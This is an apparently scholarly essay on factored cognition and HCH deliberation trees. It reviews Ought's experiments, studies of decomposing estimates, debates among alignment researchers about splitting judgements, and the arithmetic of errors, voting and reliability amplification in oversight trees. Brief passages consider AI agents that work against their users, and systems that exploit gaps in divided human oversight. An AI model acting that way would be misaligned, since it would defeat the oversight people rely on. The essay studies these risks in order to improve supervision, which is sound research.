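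Ought's own employees wrote the claims and the cases for them, and they were supposed to choose claims that a tree of depth 2 would support well. The method might do worse on claims not chosen this way. Ought says it ended this line of experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool that helped people make forecasts. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about, but nobody replied there.

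### Splitting numerical estimates

Numerical estimates are easier to study, because the right answer can be looked up in an almanac and the answers to the subquestions can be combined by multiplying. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton business school. About half estimated quantities directly, such as the number of students who dropped out of American high schools in 1969. For the dropout question, the others estimated the population, the percentage of people in education, the percentage of those in high school and the percentage of those who dropped out, and the researchers multiplied the four answers.

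To compare errors on different quantities, Armstrong and colleagues divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. Splitting gave significantly better estimates in nine of 13 comparisons and worse estimates in one. When students estimated American tobacco production directly, 64 per cent were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of those who estimated the parts.

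The benefit was largest where students knew least. Direct estimates of the number of American families were typically within 40 per cent of the truth, and splitting hardly changed them. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest. In one group, splitting reduced the median error ratio from 831 to 148, a huge improvement that still left the estimates useless. (People are poor at noticing errors on this scale. The original article gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without question.)

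Two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting can also make estimates less accurate. They gave ten problems to 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. The table shows the average error ratio for each problem, where 1 would be a perfect estimate.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
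| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* magazine | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
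| US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the first six quantities, whose true values are in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the last four, whose true values are about 4,000 or less. The number of Argentine immigrants is the most striking case. People were about as uncertain about each part as about the whole, and their errors on the parts were not independent, so the errors multiplied instead of cancelling. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two parts that are each 20 per cent too high give a product that is 44 per cent too high.

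Splitting mainly prevented enormous errors but did little to produce precise answers. Of the direct estimates, 10.9 per cent were within 10 per cent of the true value, compared with 9.0 per cent of the estimates built from parts. People who worked through the parts also became slightly less overconfident.

Probabilities can be split as well. Suppose somebody wants to know how likely a train is to be late. They can estimate the chance of snow, and then the chance of a delay with snow and without it. If A is the delay and B is the snow,

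P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) (1 − P(B)).

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, used a mathematical model to derive how the random error in a result like this depends on the component estimates, and when it is smaller than the error of a direct estimate. The paper reports no trial with people. Its formula shows why the choice of B matters. Averaging the two conditional estimates tends to even out their errors, but a mistake about the chance of snow changes the result more the further apart those estimates are.

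Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher later tested splits of this kind on 32 general-knowledge questions in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). Business students who used the splits gave more accurate probabilities, and their probabilities were more consistent when they answered the questionnaire again.

In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a 2001 review, MacGregor recommends splitting a judgement only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. He also recommends collecting several estimates, and warns that correlated errors are especially harmful when estimates are multiplied together. According to *Forecasting Principles* (Green, Graefe and Armstrong, 2010), the review covered 15 tests from three studies and found that splitting reduced error by 42 per cent when uncertainty was high. The evidence is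 limited and comes from a few researchers, but their recommendation is cautious and based on cases they found where their own method failed.

The same condition applies to judgements without numbers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers whether people can check AI safety research by splitting it into subtasks. One subtask might be judging how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about that too, but the paper considers splitting useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. If the subtasks are just as hard as the whole, the result could be like the estimates of Argentine immigration.

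### Evidence from crowd work

Companies and researchers have long split work among strangers online, a practice called crowd work. It is closer to a deliberation tree than the estimation studies are, because different people do different parts. The tasks are usually simple, although some researchers have tried harder ones.

*Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) reports on 555 non-experts who classified 1,000 app-store reviews. When the researchers divided the work into two steps, the crowd's accuracy was 63 per cent in one step and 72 per cent in the next, compared with 55 per cent in a comparison phase. This favours splitting, but 63 and 72 per cent are figures for separate steps. The accuracy of the whole sequence could be lower than either, because a sentence that the crowd wrongly screened out in the first step never reached the second.

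People may find it easier to combine the answers to subquestions than to decide whether a question needs splitting. *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) tested crowd workers on questions that require more than one fact, such as where the author of *Frankenstein* was born. When workers had the answers to the parts, they combined them correctly 97.3 per cent of the time, in about nine seconds. When they had to tell whether a question needed splitting, they were right 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, even though they had already seen many examples of both kinds. The person at each node of a deliberation tree has to make this decision. However, these were short factual questions, and combining the answers to them requires no weighing of evidence.

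In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the model GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and states its confidence from 0 to 1. People answer the subtasks where its confidence is below 0.8, and the model combines all the answers. This helps only if people do better than the model on those subtasks. In one test, which involved searching for facts, the model alone was right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for single participants and 69.4 per cent for a majority vote among them.

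Experts with a good plan can save a lot of time by dividing their work. Slides by Daniela Retelny describe an experiment in which 22 specialists in interface design, user research and web development worked in six teams from a napkin sketch. Some teams followed a planned workflow in software called Foundry, while the others used the same software but organised themselves. The planned teams averaged 13 hours and 2 minutes of work, compared with 23 hours and 47 minutes for the others. Every planned team was quicker than every self-organised team. If there were three teams of each kind, this would happen by chance one time in twenty, which is the strongest result six teams could give.

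However, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows constrain complex work, because people have to change their plans as they learn more. For instance, a programmer may discover that the design of a page cannot display the data it is meant to show. The designer then has to start again, even though the design is finished according to the plan.

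A deliberation tree is more flexible than such a plan, because a person who receives a surprising answer can ask new questions. But it responds slowly to surprises lower down. A person who discovers that their question rests on a wrong assumption can only report this to whoever asked it. If the mistake was made several levels higher, each person in between has to recognise that the report matters and pass it on, and people in other branches may keep relying on the same assumption.

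### What the experiments could detect

Ought designed its experiments so that a success would be informative. If people with ten minutes each had reliably solved problems that normally take months of study, that would have been strong evidence for factored cognition. But a failure could always be due to the players, the software, the choice of problem or the size of the tree. To measure how much splitting the work hurt performance, Ought would have needed the same programmers to solve comparable problems alone, with the same total time.

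The film-review experiment could show whether judges who see only fragments do better than chance, but it did not compare them with a fresh reader of the whole review. Ought treated the expert's opinion as the truth, but later found the truth of the claim ambiguous in five of the twelve wrong rejections. A second reader of the whole review might also have disagreed with the expert in those five cases. If so, splitting the judgement did not cause those errors.

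The experiment was also too small to show that mistakes are rare. Accepting one false claim out of 25 is compatible with a long-run rate of up to about one in five, even ignoring that Ought chose the settings afterwards. A tree with thousands of nodes would require a far more precise estimate. The experiment used at most two levels of splitting, so it could not show whether the method gets better or worse as trees get deeper.

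The studies of numerical estimates randomly assigned people to work with or without splitting and used questions with known answers, so they could show whether splitting helped or harmed accuracy. But the researchers supplied the split and the rule for combining the parts, and one person answered every part. The studies therefore could not show whether people would fail to find a good split, or whether context would be lost between people. In a small test of the first question, Armstrong and colleagues asked 11 students to split two problems themselves and gave 11 others a ready-made split. The students who made their own split did worse on both problems, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

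## The argument that some judgements cannot be split

Ought's experiments left room for both hope and doubt, because a group that fails may only have lacked practice or numbers. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 post that ordinary companies had already settled the matter. He labelled the post an uncharitable rant and warned that it gave one-sided gut reactions, harsher than his considered opinions. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

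1. People in real organisations are bad at splitting cognitive problems.
2. HCH and the methods built on it consist of people, or of models that imitate people, so they will be bad at it too.
3. Using the tree as the main way to align AI involves a great many subproblems, and the tree has to split every one of them well.
4. One subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial is therefore enough to sink the plan.

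Wentworth grants that production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable products divide work successfully. He is also more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. He thinks splitting fails elsewhere because good interfaces are scarce. An interface is a boundary that lets two people work on either side of it with only a short description of each other's part, like the boundaries between Harth's three software teams. People find it hard to discover such boundaries where nobody has found one before.

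A business owner who needs a contract knows what the company wants, and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects the contract they write together to be worse than one by an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He has seen the same with product design, where a designer who codes fluently does far better than a designer and an engineer working together. There is plenty of money in solving this problem, yet he knows of no general solution. He chose these cases because they resemble sandwiching, an experiment proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In sandwiching, a non-expert works with a model that has the expertise, and researchers compare the result with an expert's.

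An owner who is also a lawyer is a demanding standard for comparison. Most owners get a better contract with a lawyer than without one, even if someone who was both would do better still. For tasks beyond human scale, nobody has all the relevant knowledge, so the choice is between a divided judgement and an uninformed one. The divided judgement may be clearly better and still fail to catch a system that has learned to exploit its gaps.

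One commenter objected that groups achieve things that individuals cannot, and that nearly all start-ups sold for over $100 million have more than a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that success often leads to hiring rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He added that a hundred people also work a hundred times as many hours as one person. Factored cognition depends on whether the group can match one person when no member does a large share of the work.

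Another commenter offered a rough rule from a handful of projects, that a team of n people creates value about √n times as fast as one person. A hundred people then do the work of ten. Nobody should trust the rule far beyond that size, but it shows that a group can be both wasteful and useful. For the ten-by-ten tree, it gives

√1,111,111,111 ≈ 33,333 days,

or about 91 years of one person's work. The tree would waste more than 99.99 per cent of its labour and still do a lifetime's thinking. However, the members of ordinary project teams can build up an understanding over weeks, and it is precisely this that the tree does without.

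### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, replied to Wentworth with a more specific reason for bad splits, drawn from engineering. He agrees that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but in his experience they do so by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others know. He thinks the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

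Byrnes blames leaky abstractions. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use something without knowing how it works inside. Joel Spolsky's "law of leaky abstractions", as summarised in a blog post by Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, is that any attempt to hide complexity will eventually let some detail through. In his last job, Byrnes worked on algorithms, lasers, programmable chips and customers' requirements, although he was not the best person for any of these tasks. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once somebody realised that the team had slightly misunderstood what customers needed. He says such design work is very hard unless one person has a great deal of the knowledge.

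In a deliberation tree, this kind of failure can happen even when every leaf is answered correctly. Suppose the person at the top asks one helper for an algorithm and another for a laser with low enough noise to work with it. The second helper correctly reports that no affordable laser meets this requirement. The person at the top could then ask whether another algorithm would tolerate more noise. That question takes a minute to write, but only someone who knows a little about both lasers and algorithms is likely to think of it. The split was enough to answer "Will this design work?" but not "Can we build the device?", because a different algorithm might work with a noisier laser.

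Helpers can reduce the problem by reporting more than a yes or no. One helper could report how much each reduction in noise costs, and the other how much noise each algorithm tolerates. The person above them could then weigh the two without understanding either in depth. But this works only for trade-offs that somebody foresaw. It would not have revealed that the team was wrong about what its customers needed.

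Byrnes described the same difficulty differently in a discussion with Harth. In his example, a programmer can safely rely on the imperfect rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, because seeing a file path will remind her of an exception. He compared a mind to a meeting in which most people sit quietly until something comes up that they know about. In factored cognition, by this comparison, each person presents a report and leaves the room. Harth agreed that this was a problem but did not think it was necessarily unsolvable. Strong HCH lets people call a copy back with a follow-up question, but they still have to realise that this copy knows something relevant.

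People can control leaks in very large projects. In another discussion, a commenter pointed to chip factories, military operations with millions of people, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. But these projects depend on specialists who have known their own part for years and can recognise when a problem elsewhere concerns them, so they do not show that strangers with ten minutes each could do the same.

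It may help to put more knowledge into each node. One commenter, Joe Collman, suggested that Hugh could be a hand-picked team instead of one person, for instance Wentworth, Christiano, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher. A team that talks freely has some of the overlap Byrnes describes. Giving each node more time would also help, but would lose the complete written record that Ought's short turns were meant to produce.

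### Expertise that comes from long practice

Some thinking that would take one person a long time is easy to split. Cotra's example is choosing where to live. There may be hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features to check, such as safety and price. With many copies to help, she could have each copy check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and a knockout contest would pick the best one. Wentworth replied that this basically assumes problems can be split.

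Learning a profession looks harder. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful than Wentworth, thought that the business owner could match the owner-lawyer after a year of studying the relevant law. He hopes that an enormous team of copies could replace that year. The team would only have to be as capable as an expert, not reproduce what a single mind would do. But somebody still has to find a way to divide the problem that does not rely on any copy having studied for a year.

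Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ on Christiano's research, raised an extreme case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and was famous for sudden insights that he could not explain. Zhu quotes a story in which an acquaintance gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x.

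The numbers on the left add up to x(x − 1)/2. Twice that, plus x itself, has to equal the total for the whole street, so

x(x − 1) + x = n(n + 1)/2, which means x² = n(n + 1)/2.

A tree could solve this easily. The person at the top gives each of 451 helpers one value of n and asks whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only the helper with n = 288 says yes, because 288 × 289/2 = 41,616 = 204². Each task is self-contained and takes a few minutes.

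Ramanujan's answer went further. He gave a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. The continued fraction for √2 does this:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting the continued fraction off after more and more steps gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, has the form (2n + 1)/2x for a street that works. For example, 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. When asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and it came to him.

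Zhu accepts that people can verify such results by explicit reasoning, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, but he sees no reason to think that they could reproduce the intuitions behind them this way. Christiano wanted HCH to "epistemically dominate" the systems it supervises, which roughly means knowing everything they know. If an AI mathematician thought like Ramanujan, an HCH tree that could only check its theorems might not meet this standard.

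A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that Ramanujan's mind was not completely different from those of other brilliant mathematicians, so a machine that can imitate Fields Medal winners should be able to imitate him too. This may be true, but it relies on Hugh having the expertise and gives no reason to expect a tree of ordinary people to acquire it. A supervisor with experts at the nodes would need one for every field in which the AI system excels.

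Another commenter suggested that the people in the tree could work out how the AI system reasons and then reason the same way. He found this plausible but doubted that it would be quick. Understanding an opaque algorithm might require new theory, and the work required could grow much faster than the size of the computation. In a weaker version, the people in the tree would treat any computation they cannot understand within a fixed budget as a problem. That would be cautious, but it could mean rejecting the insights that make the system useful.

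Zhu's distinction limits what the case shows. For training by debate or by rating finished work, the tree may only have to recognise a good answer, not find one. But theorems are unusually easy to check because the proof contains everything a reader needs. An experienced doctor's sense that a patient is seriously ill may be just as hard to explain, with no proof to check.

### Identical copies with one goal

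Even if people in companies split problems badly, the cause could be absent from a tree of copies of one person. Wei Dai pointed out that real people have different interests, even when most of them consciously try to help, and that they are expensive, so organisations have to limit how many people they employ to coordinate the others. He argued that the economic theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources all assume that participants want different things. Without that assumption, it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist, since everyone could work as an independent contractor. If these theories are right, most such waste should disappear among copies.

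Wentworth studied the same theories and drew a different lesson. He thinks a major difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which contributions made a result better or worse. Agreeing on the goal does not solve this. Suppose Hugh combines ten honest reports on a transit system into a plan, and the plan fails in a simulation. He still has to find out which report was wrong, or whether he combined them badly. Wentworth argues that prices are useful partly because they carry this kind of information, and that they would still be useful if everyone had the same goal.

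One commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents had been spending hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They agreed instead that everyone could do as they liked but would pay the house a dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Each person could then see from the charge how much their risks affected the others, which removed most of the need to negotiate. The charge was not meant to catch cheats, since the residents trusted each other to be honest about their risks.

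Wei Dai did not dispute that prices help, but he objected that people in real organisations have a reason to claim more credit than they deserve, so experience there cannot show how hard the problem would be without that incentive. Wentworth answered that the start-ups he had worked at, with about twenty people who mostly shared a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. That is relevant evidence, although it is one person's recollection of a few companies, and even friendly colleagues are not copies of each other. Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, also pointed out that the tree has unlimited free labour, so it should not fail at a task merely because the task is laborious.

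Shah's list of differences overlaps with Wei Dai's. Typical members of a bureaucracy do not seem to him to pursue its goals, whereas he imagines the nodes as an AI system that simply tries to do its task, and identical copies should have less office politics. Developers could also design a sophisticated protocol once and use it everywhere, while in a human organisation the effort grows with the number of people. He later added that the outside world forces rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore. Finally, if each copy may ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a bureaucracy of

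2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

agents, which might use methods that no human organisation could.

Wentworth accepted only the point about protocols. He thought that if the proposals depended so heavily on protocols, they should make them central, and researchers should be testing them on people now. Human organisations do seem to benefit from protocols. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by Miton and Jackson on techniques for dividing thinking between people. Some teams ban idle conversation while landing an aeroplane or performing heart surgery, and simple controls let people drive without understanding the engine. Miton and Jackson argue that many technologies would never have evolved without such techniques. But a bad landing is easy to recognise, which helps crews improve their rules. When a tree judges work that nobody can check, it will be much harder to tell which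 of its protocols are good.

As for size, Wentworth said that bureaucracies appear to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by saying things might be different at a vastly larger scale. Shah largely conceded this, saying that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups of people with 15 minutes each do at least slightly better than smaller ones. He had mentioned size mainly as a reason to distrust intuitions about cases like Ramanujan's, since nobody can picture 10³⁰ collaborators.

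Shah was not surprised either that most of Ought's programming relays failed. Before anyone had played, he wrote that one of the harder problems seemed nearly impossible with ten minutes per person. He expected it to take over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, which was more than fifty times as long as he would need alone. A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible to him, perhaps because the fifth player would ignore the notes, work out the answer and explain it to the others. A participant later told Wentworth much the same, saying that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the problem. Shah remained hopeful because he blamed the conditions. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems, and he suspected that agreeing on a protocol in advance would have helped a lot.

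Shah and Wentworth disagree less than the tone of the post suggests. Shah thinks a coalition of copies of himself would do much better than one copy, given time to practise a protocol. Wentworth thinks a small team of his own copies would do far better than he does alone. He expects most of his copies would politely refuse to work in an HCH tree, but would do fine as a society with small teams, forums and rewards for solving problems. The two mainly disagree about whether the benefits of a small team last when the group becomes huge and each member has only minutes.

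### Which premises survive

The claim that people split problems badly holds when the problems are new, turns are short and members know little about each other's work. It is too strong as a claim about organisations in general, since large groups do useful work despite a lot of waste. The step from organisations to trees of copies is weaker. Identical copies have no conflicting interests and can follow protocols with little effort, but that does not give any of them the knowledge to see that a laser problem is really a problem with the algorithm.

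Whether one bad split is enough depends on how the tree responds to it. Collman argued that a careful HCH could spend over 99 per cent of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other. If a question was still too hard, he expected the tree to report that it could not answer, rather than give a confident wrong answer. On this view, Wentworth's argument shows that the tree is inefficient but not that it is unsafe. If the tree reports that it could not judge a case, a developer can leave that case out of the training data.

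Wentworth replied that some of the work cannot be delegated. Somebody who cannot tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably cannot tell which adviser can, and adding more advisers does not help. People watching the tree also cannot see that it has missed a crucial question unless they already know the question. Collman thought that a good team would find most of the gaps, and that the reason to use people was that nobody could list the requirements in advance. Wentworth admitted that people cannot check their own reasoning for unknown gaps either, but in that case they have no alternative.

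Wentworth is right that an unnoticed omission could defeat the plan, and extra labour might not prevent it, but he has not shown that such omissions are unavoidable. His argument is strongest against a plan that needs the tree to solve every part of AI alignment. It is weaker against using the tree to give somewhat better ratings than one person could, because such ratings can be useful even if some subproblems cannot be split.

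Both sides make predictions that researchers could test. Wentworth's position would be weaker if groups working in short turns, after practising a good protocol, regularly solved problems that normally take one person weeks of study, without any member doing a large share of the work. It would also be weaker if non-experts working with a knowledgeable model matched experts across many fields, including fields whose problems have no obvious split.

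The hopeful view would be less plausible if practised groups with 30-minute turns and an agreed protocol kept failing at problems that their own members could solve alone in an afternoon. Copies of an AI model would allow a stricter test, because they are identical and can all use the same protocol. Researchers could limit each copy to a small part of the problem and compare groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand copies. If the larger groups did no better, Shah's condition for optimism about size would not be met.

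## How independent errors add up in a tree

A deliberation tree can go wrong if someone splits a question badly, answers a leaf question wrongly, or draws the wrong conclusion from correct answers.

The arithmetic is simplest if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one node does not change the chance of a mistake at another. Errors from a shared misconception are not independent, and voting does not correct them, so all the figures for voting are best cases.

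### One mistake among hundreds of tasks

Suppose that each leaf has the same chance e of a wrong answer. With n leaves, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

A tree that splits every question in three and goes five levels deep has 3⁵ = 243 leaves. If each leaf has an independent 1 per cent chance of being answered wrongly, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁴³, or about 91 per cent.

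Under the weakest-link rule, these errors mostly cause true conclusions to be rejected. If the conclusion is true and every step beneath it is sound, one person wrongly rejecting a step is enough to reject the conclusion, which happens 91 per cent of the time. If the conclusion is false because exactly one leaf is false, the tree accepts it only if the person at that leaf wrongly passes it and the other 242 people all pass theirs, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99²⁴² ≈ 0.0009. Acceptance is still good evidence, since a true conclusion is 99 times as likely to be accepted as this false one, but the tree rarely accepts either. Ought's film-review experiment showed the same pattern on a small scale.

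Voting repairs the leaves cheaply. If five people answer each leaf independently and the majority decides, the leaf goes wrong only when at least three of them do:

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵ ≈ 0.00000985 for e = 0.01.

Over 243 leaves, this gives about a 0.24 per cent chance of any error, so five times the work has made an error nearly 400 times less likely.

Where the vote happens matters a great deal. With voting at the leaves, a true conclusion is accepted 99.8 per cent of the time. If the same 1,215 answers instead filled five complete trees, each tree would accept a true conclusion only 8.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote on the five final verdicts would accept it about 0.6 per cent of the time.

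People can also make mistakes at the internal nodes. This tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 of them, and the person at each has to split a question and later combine the replies, which adds 242 tasks. If people also get 1 per cent of these wrong, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the tree is 99.2 per cent without voting and 91.2 per cent with voting at the leaves alone. If five people do every task and vote on the result, the chance drops to 0.48 per cent.

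That last figure is optimistic, because answers can be counted as votes only if some of them match. Five people judging whether a step is sound have only two answers to choose from, but if they are splitting the question of how a city should price its roads, they will probably write five different lists of subquestions, all of which may be reasonable. Somebody then has to judge how the lists compare, and that judgement can also be wrong.

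### When the person who combines the answers can fail

A majority rule behaves quite differently from the weakest-link rule. If three people answer the same question and each is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When three independent answers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. A second majority vote, among three such groups, reduces the error rate to 0.23 per cent. With five levels of voting, the tree has 243 leaves and the answer at the top is wrong about twice in a billion billion cases. Under the weakest-link rule, which accepts a conclusion only if every leaf supports it, a true conclusion would be accepted about once in 130 billion cases with the same leaves. The two rules differ in sensitivity, meaning how easily a few wrong answers can overturn the answer above them.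 However, all 243 leaves in the tree of majorities are answers to the same question, and a useful tree also has to combine answers to different questions.

All this assumes that nobody miscounts. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, asked what happens if the component that takes the majority is itself unreliable. Let η be the chance that each of its three inputs is wrong, and let ε be the chance that the component reports the opposite of the majority. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the component works, or if the majority is right and the component fails. Writing Θ for 3η² − 2η³, the new error rate is

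η′ = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The error rate stops changing when η′ = η. One solution is always η = ½, where the output is no better than a coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0,

whose solutions are

η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

If ε is less than one sixth, the smaller solution is a stable level below one half, and the error rate settles there as long as it starts below one half. At one sixth, both solutions equal one half. Above one sixth, neither solution is a real number, and the error rate climbs towards one half however accurate the leaves are. The table starts with leaves that are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

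| Chance that combining fails | After one level | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.23% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 10.4% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 50% |

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) credits Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that one sixth is the exact failure-rate threshold for tree-shaped circuits of three-input components, however they are arranged. Below that threshold, every yes-or-no function has a tree that computes it with an error rate a fixed distance below one half. At or above it, some functions have no such tree. Evans and Schulman extended the result to components with any odd number of inputs. The threshold rises to 23.3 per cent with five inputs and about 44 per cent with 101. Sun (2025)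 also derived how many inputs are enough for a desired level of reliability.

A network that alternates useful work with voting tolerates less error. In the useful steps, a mistake in any of three inputs may spoil the output, so the error can grow to ε + 3η before the next vote reduces it. Von Neumann's first construction for this case works only if components fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. To keep the final error at 2 per cent, they must fail no more than 0.41 per cent of the time. Each further level of the original network also roughly triples the number of components, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical. His second construction, which sends every signal along a large bundle of wires, needs far fewer components, on the order of N log N to replace N perfect ones, according to Gacs in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*.

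People in a deliberation tree can avoid part of this problem. Five people can read the same three replies and each draw a conclusion, and a computer program, which practically never fails, can count their votes. The condition for accuracy is then the one in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, by Shapley and Grofman, restates for voters who are equally competent and decide independently. If each voter is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. The one-sixth limit still applies where a single person has to read three long reports and work out what most of them support.

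### Reliability amplification

Christiano saw in 2016 that HCH and amplification have the same problem. If each copy behaves badly 1 per cent of the time and a person relies on ten copies, at least one will behave badly in nearly 10 per cent of cases. Repeated amplification could make failure almost certain, even if the initial failure rate were extremely small. He proposed countering this with reliability amplification, which combines several agents into one that fails less often.

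He had in mind agents that work against their user, which is a worse failure than a slip. Each agent does this with probability ε and is on the user's side with probability 1 − ε. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

If two of the three agents are bad, the group will probably fail, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. Having just one bad agent is far more common, at about 3ε. If the group then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would again be about ε. The scheme therefore helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance.

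Suppose that ε is 1 per cent and that two good agents let a bad proposal through one time in ten. The group then fails with probability

3 × 0.01 × 0.99² × 0.1 + 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0032.

A second round, with three such groups in place of the three agents, reduces this to about 0.1 per cent. A person who relies on ten of these groups of nine is back to a 1 per cent chance of error. In this example, each copy has to be replaced by nine just to keep reliability from falling when a question is split into ten.

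Besides requiring extra copies, reliability amplification makes the group less capable, because agents who spend time criticising each other's proposals have less time to think about the decision. Christiano's condition for success is that the capability lost for each tenfold gain in reliability is smaller than the capability gained, through capability amplification, for each tenfold loss in reliability. He thought this quite plausible but far from certain.

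The scheme also needs good agents to agree. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and every agent picks among them at random. If agents cannot recognise good answers that differ from their own, no vote will reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. Agreement is harder on a long plan, because the agents have to agree on the reasoning behind the first step. Otherwise, if the agent that proposed it turns out to be bad, the others cannot continue the plan. The agents must also be about equally able, since a bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two may win the vote with a proposal whose flaw they cannot see.

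### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Even when everyone combines their own answers correctly, a vote on the subquestions can contradict a vote on the overall question. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a research paper is sound, which requires both correct experiments and an accurate write-up.

| | Correct experiments? | Accurate write-up? | Sound paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
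| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The paper passes if the reviewers vote on the premises but fails if they vote on the conclusion. Researchers who study group judgement call this the discursive dilemma.

A group can be systematically wrong about a conclusion even when it is right about each premise. MacIver (2019), in *Boltzmann Samplers for Consistent Epistemic Actors*, considers two true premises and judges who get each one right independently with probability p. A judge accepts the conclusion only after getting both right, which has probability p². If p is between 0.5 and about 0.71, p² is below one half, so a large group will probably be right about each premise but wrong about the conclusion. The next table gives the chance of a correct verdict when p is 0.6.

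| Which premises are true | 3 judges, voting on premises | 3 judges, voting on conclusion | 101 judges, voting on premises | 101 judges, voting on conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
| One | 77% | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A direct vote on the conclusion is biased towards rejection for the same reason as the weakest-link rule. This bias makes the vote slightly more accurate when the conclusion is false and far less accurate when it is true.

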